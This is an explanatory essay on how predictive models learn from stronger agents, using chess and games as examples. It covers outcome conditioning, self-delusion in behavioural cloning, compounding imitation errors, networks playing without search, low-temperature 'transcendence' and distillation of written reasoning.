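Suppose White is equally likely to play either of two moves, and wins 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other. A predictor that knows White will win should give the better move a probability of 60%, and the worse move 40%, since White often wins after that too. It should also expect worse moves from Black, because Black blunders in many of the games that White wins.

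One commenter on the essay suggested that a good enough predictor, trained on chess records that name the winner first, could play at a superhuman level if you started the record with "This is a game which white/black wins". The bound gives a reason to doubt this if the records are of human games. If White wins half of them, naming White as the winner can at most double the probability of any particular game, so a superhuman game with a probability of one in a billion would rise to at most two in a billion.

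A rarer result could change the model's predictions much more. If the header recorded a human win over Stockfish without odds, the model might assign a higher probability to extraordinary moves. It would also have to account for the possibility that the human cheated or that the header is wrong.

The doubling limit applies to whole games in which the model forecasts both sides. We can't infer from it how well a model would do against a real opponent, who has no reason to make the mistakes that the label predicts.

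### Models prompted with ratings and results

Language models don't always make much use of a header. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) got OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to play chess by having it continue game records. His header listed Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, their ratings as 2900 and 2800, and the result as a draw. He thought these details mattered little, but he didn't test this.

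The moves could influence the model's choice more than the header did. When White brought out the king on the second move, a joke opening known as the Bongcloud, the model brought out Black's king too. This is a terrible reply for a player trying to win, but a reasonable prediction of what people do in joke games.

Carlini also gave the model positions reached through bizarre sequences of moves. It was only half as good at solving them as when the same positions came from real games. He suggested that the model might have inferred that the players were weak, or that the strange moves might have made it lose track of the board.

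*ChessGPT* (2023) reports that changing the players' ratings made only minor differences to the move scores of another model, which was trained on both chess games and writing about chess. The paper suggests that the model may have learned an average way of playing for all ratings.

Allie also receives the players' ratings before the first move. When Zhang and colleagues set it to a rating of 2500 and had it always choose the move it thought most likely, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated 2500. A version that also searched ahead, for longer in positions where it expected a human to think longer, performed at 2528. The search also improved its predictions of human moves, but only for players rated 2300 or above. A model that is given a player's rating may therefore still need to search to find that player's moves.

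CHSM8 responds to written descriptions of how to play. For its training data, Badanin had language models describe how one side had played in each of about 30 million cases, without giving them the players' names or the result. The correct description lowered the loss on that side's moves by about 0.19 bits per move, and a description of a different game raised it by about 0.24 bits. The descriptions can mention details such as castling and sacrifices, so they reveal some of the moves.

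Instructions that named particular actions worked well. When the prompt told CHSM8 to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 94% of its games against Stockfish, up from 13%. Instructions about skill did much less. "Play like an 800 rated player" had no measurable effect on its strength. Badanin's explanation is that the training data didn't describe weak play. But "Bring your queen out early and push random pawns" lowered its rating from 1794 to 1637.

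He also tested whether a player's name helped, using games by 99 of the world's top players. The correct name again saved about 0.19 bits per move, or about 8.7 bits over an average of 45 moves per player in each game. This is more than the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 99 players because, without the name, the model's input did not distinguish those 99 from other strong players, so the name supplied more than 6.6 bits of information. CHSM8's loss also adds up separate predictions for the piece, its starting square and its destination, so it probably counts some of the saving more than once.

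Other researchers have deliberately put the result before the actions in order to choose actions. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, learns from records that include the total reward still to come, called the return. To use it, you specify a high return, and it predicts the actions that would go with that return. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) applied this to Atari video games. At each step, the model processes the screen and then the return before it predicts the action.

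For *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then had it play an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. Without a result label, the model averaged 0.57 moving first and 0.33 moving second. Conditioning it on victory raised these averages to 0.71 and 0.62.

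The first player wins 51% of all possible games and the second player wins 31%, so the label is worth at most about 1 bit for the first player and 1.7 bits for the second. Less than two bits nearly doubled the model's score when it moved second, so a small change in log loss can make a big difference to who wins. The model still scored well below a perfect player, partly because it chose each move as if its later moves would be as careless as those in its training games.

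## What happens when a model acts on its own forecasts

Any model that predicts an expert's moves can also play, by making the most likely move or sampling one from its forecast at each turn. In behavioural cloning, researchers train a model to predict an expert's action in each situation, then let it act on its predictions. A language model does much the same when it writes, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues.

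RandomBlue, which drew its moves from your forecasts of Deep Blue's, lost because its choices did not depend on which moves were good. A trained model that acts on its own forecasts has a further problem, because it makes its next forecast as if the expert had chosen the move the model just made.

### The stock trader

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private data. She buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades and profits, but the records leave out the information she used to predict the price.

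If price rises and falls are equally common, the model gives a 50% chance each to the trader buying and selling. Once it sees which she has chosen, it predicts with certainty that she will profit. Nobody could predict better without her information, and the forecasts of profit are always right.

Now the model trades in her place. It buys half the time and sells half the time, regardless of which way the price is about to move, so it profits on only half its trades. But it still predicts a profit every time, because every trade in its training data was profitable. That forecast had zero log loss in training, but now it has infinite log loss on the half of the trades that aren't profitable.

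The trader's purchase is evidence that the price will rise, but the model's purchase is evidence only of what the random number generator produced. Both appear in the record as "buy", so the model makes the same forecast after either. Neither more records of the trader nor a larger model would help.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gave an earlier account of these "self-delusions". In one example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert has to work out which machine is best from the plays and the payouts.

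Suppose the model has just played machine 3 and lost. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine when it is the best one, so the expert choosing machine 3 would be evidence that it is the best. The loss is evidence against that, since losing is three times as likely on a bad machine. If the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and also counts the loss, it doubles its odds on machine 3 relative to any other machine (6 × 1/3 = 2). It will keep raising its odds on a machine each time it plays that machine, even if it loses every time.

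Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays each by a model that makes this mistake. In two of them it settled on a bad machine. In one, it played machine 3 nineteen times, although only five of the twenty plays paid out.

The remedy is to leave out the factor of six whenever the model chose the machine itself, and to learn only from the payout. In causal inference terms, the model then treats its own actions as interventions, which are evidence about their effects but not about anything that came before. With this correction, the model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs.

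To apply the correction, you need a model that represents the hidden fact separately from the expert's choices. A model trained only to continue records makes the same forecast for what follows "machine 3" whether the expert or the model itself chose it. How to learn the difference between these two cases from records alone was an open problem when Ortega and colleagues wrote.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in language models. Asked who wrote a research paper, a model that doesn't know might guess "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so once "Maxwell" is in the text, the model may continue as if Maxwell had written the paper.

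### What a chess player finds by search

A strong chess player also has information missing from the record, which shows the moves but not the calculations behind them. To a model that can't repeat those calculations, their results are like the trader's private data. This comparison is an inference from the two papers, and neither states it.

The queen sacrifice described earlier is an example. It worked in 2% of positions, and Deep Blue played it only in those. A model trained on Deep Blue's games would correctly predict a win whenever Deep Blue played the sacrifice. If the model drew the sacrifice from its own forecast of Deep Blue's moves and played it, it would predict a win just as confidently, but the sacrifice would fail 98% of the time.

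The comparison fails because the answer can in principle be worked out from the chess position, but not from past trades or the locksmith's dials. A larger model, or one that searches, can therefore reduce the problem in chess.

The mistake should also be easier to notice in chess. After an unsound sacrifice, the opponent takes the queen, and within a few moves even a weak model may recognize that the position is lost. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little when the observations reveal most of what was hidden. Self-delusion should matter more just after the sacrifice, when only a long calculation could show that the sacrifice has failed.

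### The three-card game

Records can also leave out how good the player is. Douglas and colleagues show why this matters with a game where a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Starting with a diamond and then playing a heart always loses.

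The model learns from agents that choose every card at random. Among those that start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to play two more, so a quarter of them win. Among those that start with a heart, half win. The probability that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

P(diamond | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

If you condition the model on winning and let it play, it will choose the safe heart first with probability 2/3. This matches the winners in its training data, but it is a poor way to play. Every winner that started with a diamond also played diamonds in the next two rounds, so the conditioned model would do the same after starting with a diamond, and it would win every time. But it picks its first card as though a random player would play the remaining rounds.

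Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For example, a chess model trained on amateur games might avoid a gambit that only works if followed by six accurate moves. Amateurs who try it usually make a mistake, so few winners in the training data played it. The model would avoid the gambit even if it could find all six moves once conditioned on winning.

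### Retraining on the model's own actions

So far the models have learned only from what other agents did. They can also act, record what happens, and train on those records.

Suppose we train a new model on the three-card games that the conditioned model wins. The conditioned model starts with a diamond a third of the time and wins all of those games. It starts with a heart two thirds of the time and wins half of those. Half of its wins therefore start with a diamond, so the new model will start with a diamond half the time. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond.

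| Rounds of retraining | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83% |
| 3 | 4/5 | 90% |
| 4 | 8/9 | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches perfect play in any game with a fixed length, finitely many situations and a win-or-lose reward at the end. The original model has to give every move a nonzero probability, because it can't learn from a winning sequence of moves that it never plays. The proof also assumes that each new model perfectly fits the winning games of the one before.

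They tested retraining on the tic-tac-toe model described earlier, the Decision Transformer conditioned on victory. Twice, they recorded 10,000 of its games and retrained it on them. When it moved first, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round of retraining and rose after the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only establishes that incoherence disappears in the limit.

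A second experiment recreated the stock trader's problem with a padlock. The player flips 15 switches one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, but the correct settings of the other five vary. The experts know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong, so the lock opens as soon as they finish. A model trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open, even after its own guesses.

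The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, which would be zero if the model's forecasts of success were accurate, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the model's success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The same would happen to the model in the trader's place. After retraining on its own trades, it would correctly forecast a 50% chance of profit on each trade, but it would still profit on only half of them. It can learn from feedback that it is guessing without learning which way the price will go.

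In chess, feedback can supply more of the missing information. In the ten-position game described earlier, a model that gave each plausible move a probability of 1/3 would win about 17 games in a million. Each of those games contains the whole winning line, so a model retrained on them would play that line every time, although nobody had calculated why it wins. Real chess positions rarely repeat, so the model would also have to learn something from its wins that applies to new positions.

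### Small errors over long trajectories

Even a model with all the expert's information will sometimes make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the trajectory's length. If the model disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and each of T steps can cost at most 1, then

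model's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a mistake can take the model into situations that the expert's demonstrations never covered. The model has little to guide it there, so it makes further mistakes.

For example, suppose a model drives along a narrow road for 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If each mistake spoiled only the step where it happened, the model would lose 0.1 steps on average. But suppose the first mistake puts the car in a ditch. The expert never drove into a ditch, so the model has not learned how to get out and loses every remaining step. Its average loss is then about 4.9 steps. On a road twice as long, the average loss is about 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

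This result became a standard argument against relying on recorded demonstrations alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is avoidable if the model trains with log loss, as language models do. Their main guarantee requires some setting of the model's parameters to reproduce the expert exactly. It also takes the total reward from a trajectory to have a fixed maximum R, so that longer trajectories don't simply have more to lose. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the guarantee is

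expert's reward − model's reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of candidate models, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, 14,000 trajectories and a 5% chance of failure, the model loses at most 1% of R. The length of the trajectories doesn't appear in the formula, so this is true for 40 steps or 4,000, provided that longer tasks don't require more candidate models. They need not if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

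The total log loss on a trajectory measures how well the model predicts the whole trajectory. With enough training, the model is therefore unlikely to depart from the expert anywhere along the way. Until it first departs, it is only in situations the expert would have reached, so errors cannot build up.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, and found that the imitators did no worse on longer trajectories. But in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, which is harder to learn.

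### When the model cannot represent the expert

By Vinge's Principle, a predictor weaker than its agent can't meet the condition that it reproduce the expert. A class of models that doesn't include the expert is misspecified.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how training goes wrong in this case. They measure the difference between the model's trajectories and the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, D², which is zero when the two have the same probability distribution. They then look for guarantees of the form

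D²(trained model, expert) ≤ C × D²(best available model, expert) + sampling error.

The best available model is the one in the class closest to the expert. The sampling error disappears as the amount of data grows. The approximation factor, C, limits how much further from the expert the trained model can be than the best available one. If C is 1, enough data will give you a model as close as the best available. If C is 100, the trained model's squared distance from the expert may be a hundred times the best available model's.

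For ordinary log-loss training, C grows at least in proportion to the length of the trajectory, which researchers call the horizon, H. A simplified example shows why. Suppose training has to select one of two models of an expert who plays 100-move games:

- Model A predicts every move perfectly in 999 games out of 1,000. In the remaining game, it gives each of the expert's moves a probability of only 50%.
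- Model B gives the expert's move a probability of 99.94% in every position.

Model A's average log loss is 0.1 bits per game, because it loses 100 bits in one game out of 1,000. Model B's is about 0.087 bits, so training selects it. But when the models play, Model B departs from the expert in about 58 games in 1,000, compared with about one for Model A.

If the games last 200 moves, both log losses double and training still selects Model B. Model B then departs from the expert in about 113 games out of 1,000, while Model A still departs in one. Log loss penalizes Model A for every move of its bad game, including those made after the game has already gone wrong. This exaggerates the harm done by Model A's rare failures, and the exaggeration grows with the length of the games.

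Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a different training method could avoid this. One existing statistical method compares models by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories and limits how much any single trajectory can count. It keeps C constant however long the trajectories are, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The researchers prove that for any method that adds up a separate penalty for each step, C grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

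To see what efficient algorithms could achieve, they studied a simplified language model that scores possible next tokens using a weighted sum of fixed features. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they proved that no efficient algorithm can in general keep C constant, or even limit its growth to a power of log H. They didn't rule out growth like √H. For the case with only two possible tokens, they found an efficient algorithm that reduces C to about H/K for any fixed K, although the computation it needs rises steeply as K increases.

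The loss of reward that misspecification could cause grows with the square root of C. If C is proportional to the trajectory length H, making trajectories four times as long doubles the possible loss.

These are worst-case results, and the proof for step-by-step penalties uses an example in which the best available model is extremely close to the expert. A weak predictor of a champion is usually far from the champion. If it mispredicts one move in ten, it will differ from the champion's play at least once in nearly every 40-move game. At that distance, a guarantee of this form is vacuous, whatever C is. Rohatgi and colleagues also question whether this way of measuring misspecification suits language models.

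### What feedback from acting repairs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger to address compounding errors. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model retrains on all the answers collected so far. In the driving example, the model would learn what to do in a ditch. The researchers' tests included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where DAgger did better than earlier methods.

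With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get the car back on the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. In chess, u can be large, because even Kasparov would probably lose to a strong opponent if he took over just after the model had given away its queen.

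*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) looks at what a learner weaker than its expert gains from asking such questions. It introduces an algorithm called OVI, which also asks the expert about situations that the learner reaches. The learner has to be able to represent the expert's value function, but not the expert's choices. The value function gives the reward to expect after each possible action if the expert then took over.

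Without further assumptions, recordings alone provably cannot give the same benefit. In simulated tasks, OVI outperformed both DAgger and ordinary behavioural cloning, and its advantage was largest when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

This is useful when an expert's choices are complicated for reasons that don't affect the result. A perfect tic-tac-toe player might choose an opening square by some elaborate rule, and a learner could ignore the rule and still never lose. It is less useful when the hard part is telling good moves from bad ones. A weaker chess player can't have the expert's value function, because picking the highest-valued move each time would make them at least as strong as the expert.

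Such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learner has to act to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. Some earlier methods saved time by having the learner start practising from situations in the expert's demonstrations. But a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point and still be unable to get halfway. Another robot might bring a peg close to a hole, as a person would, and then be unable to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

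Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the learner can do better if it also practises from situations it would reach by following the best policy it is capable of, which may be one the expert would never choose. They found the same in simulated control and walking tasks.

In the three-card game, the model was wrong to be cautious, because it would have followed a diamond with two more. A weak chess player may be right to avoid a queen sacrifice, even in a position where a grandmaster would play it and win. The grandmaster's games can't show whether the weaker player could finish the attack, but a few dozen games in which the weaker player tries the sacrifice would give a good idea.

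## How well models trained on stronger players and reasoners perform

A model trained on a much stronger agent can play very well and still lose most of its games to that agent. Chess gives the clearest measurements, because researchers can train a network on a program's evaluations, have the network play without search, and rate the network and the program on the same scale.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, took positions from 10 million Lichess games, most of them between people of widely varying strength. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced about 15 billion labelled moves. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the labels. The largest had 270 million parameters, the internal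 numbers that training adjusts.

The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. No separate program searches through the opponent's replies, although the network may do some lookahead internally.

In a tournament between programs, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for the Stockfish setting that supplied its labels. With a gap of 412 points, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 0.09 per game. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. The network can't have solved the puzzles from memory, since only about 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data.

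The network also reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. This rating is on a different scale, so it doesn't mean the network is better than the Stockfish setting rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that it did so much better against people partly because people tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and partly because programs are better at punishing its occasional blunders. Most of its losses to programs were each due to a single tactical blunder. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling such networks "grandmaster-level" because nobody has tested them in slow games.

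This network learned the value of every legal move, including terrible ones that Stockfish would never play. Stockfish's own games would show only one move per position and contain few serious mistakes. Because the positions came from human games, the network also learned what to do after the kinds of mistakes people make.

The network still had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all win easily, it gives each of them nearly a 100% chance of winning, so these estimates don't help it choose between them. It may switch from one winning plan to another and eventually allow a draw. The researchers worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning.

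The networks were also much weaker in unfamiliar positions. The smallest, with 9 million parameters, had a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. The argument for Vinge's Principle concerns a predictor that can identify the stronger player's move in every position, and good results in ordinary games don't show that a network can do this.

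### Learning moves or learning outcomes

Ruoss and colleagues also used 9-million-parameter networks to compare three things a network could learn from Stockfish: the value of every legal move, the value of the position as a whole, and the move Stockfish ranked best. The first three columns of results come from networks trained on the same million games. For the last column, the researchers gave each network the same number of labels. The Elo ratings are relative to the network that learned only the best move.

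| What the network learned to predict | Moves matching Stockfish's | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of every legal move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| The value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Training a model to predict the value of every move gave the best results partly because it provided about 30 times as many labels. With the same number of labels, it did no better than training a model to predict the value of the position. A model trained to predict only the best move was still about 250 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.19 against either of the other two models.

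The network that learned positions matched only 1.8 percentage points more of Stockfish's moves than the network that learned best moves, but it solved many more puzzles and was 257 points stronger when trained on the same games. As with the Maia models, two players can match another player's moves at nearly the same rate and still differ greatly in strength.

A label that gives only the best move doesn't show how much the choice matters. Suppose two moves win equally easily in one position, while in another only one move avoids checkmate. Stockfish labels one move as best in each position. Log loss then penalizes a network as much for preferring the other winning move as for preferring a move that allows checkmate. A network that learns the values of moves can tell these cases apart.

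Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would disappear if the network learned Stockfish's ratings of all the moves instead of only its top choice. They didn't test this, but a newer network for Leela offers some support. It was trained to predict how much Leela's search explored each move, as well as the results of games. When Monroe and colleagues had it play without search, it reached a rating of 2374 by playing the move it gave the highest probability. It reached 2466 by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best, so the gap was 92 points rather than 250.

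Some of those 92 points probably come from extra computation, since evaluating every resulting position takes about 20 times as much computation as predicting a move once. The value networks in the experiment by Ruoss and colleagues had a similar advantage in computation over the network that predicted moves.

The comparison shows that learning outcomes can be more useful than learning moves, but these outcomes are very different from the result at the end of a game record. A game gives a model only one result to learn from. Stockfish ran a separate search for each possible move to estimate how good the resulting position would be. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can gain when a stronger agent works out the consequences of every move in advance. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that knowing a game's result saves a model very little log loss.

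### Networks that predict their own search

AlphaZero and Leela also let us compare a predictor with the agent it predicts. Like AlphaGo, each combines a search with a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. The search examines promising moves more often, and the system usually plays the move it examined most. The network is trained to predict how often the search will examine each move.

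Without search, the network is therefore a predictor of the full program. It has the same knowledge of chess but less computation to choose each move. The table compares the two using ratings from the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, and also includes their own network.

| Network playing without search | Rating | Stronger agent | Rating | Network's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 0.09 |
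| Leela's move predictor | 2292 | Leela with 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 0.04 |
| AlphaZero's move predictor | 1777 | AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 0.02 |

A simulation is one pass of the search along a line of play. The searches that produced the training data may have used different settings, so these comparisons between each network and the agent it learned to predict are approximate.

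A network can keep improving without ever catching up with its search. When the network gets better at suggesting moves, the search spends less time on bad ones and so improves too. The network then learns to predict this improved search. Leela's developers have used this process for years, and the program with search is still far stronger than the network alone.

Better network designs have narrowed the gap with other programs. Monroe and colleagues trained the newer Leela network on games in which an earlier version examined 600 positions per move. It reached a rating of 2374, which is 278 points above an older Leela network of about the same size. It also beat the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues while using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. The Stockfish setting rated 2711 did not play in this tournament. If its rating carried over, it would still be 245 points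 ahead of the Leela network's better mode, which evaluates the position after each possible move.

Small differences between these ratings may not mean much. Badanin rated the networks from Ruoss and colleagues by having them play Stockfish, and the 136-million-parameter network came out 79 points ahead of the larger one. In the tournament run by Monroe and colleagues, the same network was 42 points behind. But search made a large difference in Badanin's tests too, where a recent model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from a shallow search, although it then took 30 times as long to choose each move.

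Researchers have also tried to build some of the benefits of search into the network itself. DiffuSearch, a model from *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), predicts the next move using information about future play, without running a separate search program.

### How far the network can see

To find where a network without search begins to fail, Miłosz and colleagues gave a Leela network positions in which one side could force checkmate. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose was correct. It solved 99.9% of the positions with mate in one move, 92.6% with mate in three, 77.2% with mate in four, and 58.0% with mate in five.

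The probability it assigned to the whole solution fell even faster. If the network had sampled its moves from its own forecasts, as RandomBlue did, its typical chance of playing the complete mate in five would have been about 16%. This figure is a geometric mean, so it is pulled down strongly by positions where the network had almost no chance.

The researchers then tried to improve the network's play without search by having it play against itself. They trained it to make moves that improved its estimated chance of winning, and penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network had considered promising. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained only 16.6 Elo points, give or take about 8. Another version solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%.

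Most of the new puzzle solutions were moves the original network had nearly chosen. The table covers the 6,840 positions where that network chose a wrong move.

| Probability the original network gave the right move | Positions | Share corrected by self-play training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 390 | None |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Over 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

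In 71% of the 6,840 positions, the network had ranked the right move second. The training never corrected a position where the right move had ranked sixth or lower. It was short and deliberately kept the network close to its original forecasts, so longer or less constrained training might correct more positions. Still, these results suggest that it is much easier to move the right answer into first place when the network already ranks it highly.

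Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating dropped by 258 points. Puzzle positions always contain something to find, and they differ from the positions the network reaches in its own games. The network had become better at winning once an opportunity appeared, but much worse at the rest of chess.

### Outplaying everyone in the training data

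A model can also become stronger than the players it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games. Each model trained only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models predicted the text of a game one character at a time, without the board position as input.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

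The two successful models did this only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how closely a model sticks to its most likely choices. If q is the forecast probability of a move and T is the temperature, the usual rule is

chance of playing the move ∝ q^(1/T).

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it forecasts for that move, as RandomBlue did. Lower temperatures favour the most likely move. For example, if a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it plays the first about 66% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and more than 99% of the time at 0.1.

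At a low temperature, the model works much like a vote among the players it learned from. Suppose 60% of amateurs would find the best move in a position, and the other 40% would split evenly among four bad moves. A good predictor gives the best move a probability of 60% and each bad move 10%. It will play the best move 60% of the time if it samples moves from these probabilities, but every time if it always plays the most likely move.

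Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that samples from perfectly accurate predictions of its teachers' choices can't beat the best teacher, because its average result equals the average of theirs. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable choices, can help when the teachers make different mistakes, because they agree on the correct choice more often than on any one mistake.

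A model can also outperform its teachers if they are good at different things. One player might be excellent in openings and another in endgames. A model that learned from both could play a better game than either, even though each of its moves is one that at least one of them could have found.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish evaluate positions from 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature almost to zero raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain was small in most positions but over five points in some, so the vote seems to help mainly by preventing occasional serious mistakes.

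A vote can't help if most of the players make the same mistake. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins, but only 2% of amateurs would see it and the rest would play the same quiet move. At a temperature of 1, the model sacrifices its queen 2% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 0.04% of the time, so the vote makes the model worse in this position.

If none of the players would find the sacrifice, it gets no votes, and changing the temperature won't help. A real model will give it some small probability, but may give just as much to moves that lose immediately. The model might still find the sacrifice by applying something it learned from other positions, but this would be generalization rather than voting. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

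The researchers suspect that the model capped at 1500 failed because the players it learned from were less varied. Players in the higher-rated data did agree more about what to play, but the researchers could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Most of these positions came from openings, so the measurement is weak evidence about the middle of the game, where the decisive mistakes may occur.

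Lower temperatures also help networks that learned from a strong program. Miłosz and colleagues found that the original Leela network was 361 points weaker when it drew its moves at random from its forecasts than when it drew them from sharpened forecasts. In one position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the mating move a probability of 68.7% and a harmless check 26.6%. Drawing from those forecasts would miss the mate nearly a third of the time, even though the network ranked it first.

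However, sharpening the forecasts cannot close the gap between a network and its search. In the tournament ratings, Leela's move predictor already played its top choice after the first few moves and was still 566 points behind the search. The network falls short because its top choice is wrong in some positions, whereas scattered errors are a large part of the gap between a group of amateurs and the stronger player they could form by combining their choices.

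### Writing down the reasoning

A stronger language model, called the teacher, can write out its reasoning before giving an answer. This gives the model that learns from it, called the student, a fuller record than a list of chess moves.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes long passages of reasoning before it answers. It also released several smaller models that it had trained on text written by R1. Training a smaller model this way is a form of distillation.

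Written reasoning helps because it replaces one hard prediction with many easier ones. Suppose a model has to predict the answer to 47 × 86 but can't do the whole calculation at once. It may still narrow the answer to about 20 numbers near 4,000 that end in 2. If it gives each of them a 5% probability, its log loss on the answer is about 4.3 bits.

Now suppose the teacher writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 4,042. Each result is much easier to predict once the earlier ones are on the page. If the student assigns 95% probability to each of the three results, its total loss on them is only about 0.22 bits. A student that has learned to write these steps itself will get the right answer about 86% of the time (0.95³).

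The student also has to predict how the teacher will divide up the problem. The teacher could have started with 50 × 86 and subtracted 3 × 86, so this choice may add another bit or two to the student's log loss. But both methods work, so failing to predict which one the teacher used has no effect on whether the student gets the right answer.

Writing also gives the student more computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token and can use what it has already written when it predicts the next one. The Leela network has to find the first move of a mate in five in a single pass, while a model that wrote out the possible replies would have many more passes to find it.

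Some steps remain hard for the student even when the teacher writes everything down. A mathematical proof may depend on choosing an unusual equation near the beginning. The student may find every later step easy but not know how the teacher thought of the equation. When the student writes its own proof, it may pick a useless equation and continue as confidently as if the teacher had chosen it. This would be another case of the self-delusion described earlier.

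A student model also can't predict a teacher's exact words. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured how well a 7-billion-parameter student predicted the reasoning of several teachers before training on any of it. For a sample of six teachers, its average log loss ranged from about 0.8 to 2.0 bits per token. A 1,000-token solution would have a total loss of 800 to 2,000 bits, so the student has practically no chance of reproducing it word for word.

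Much of that loss must come from choices that don't affect the answer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that when students trained on a teacher's reasoning, most of the largest changes in token probability were in stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student can therefore reduce its loss considerably by learning its teacher's style, even if it doesn't learn to solve the problems.

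### Do stronger teachers produce better students?

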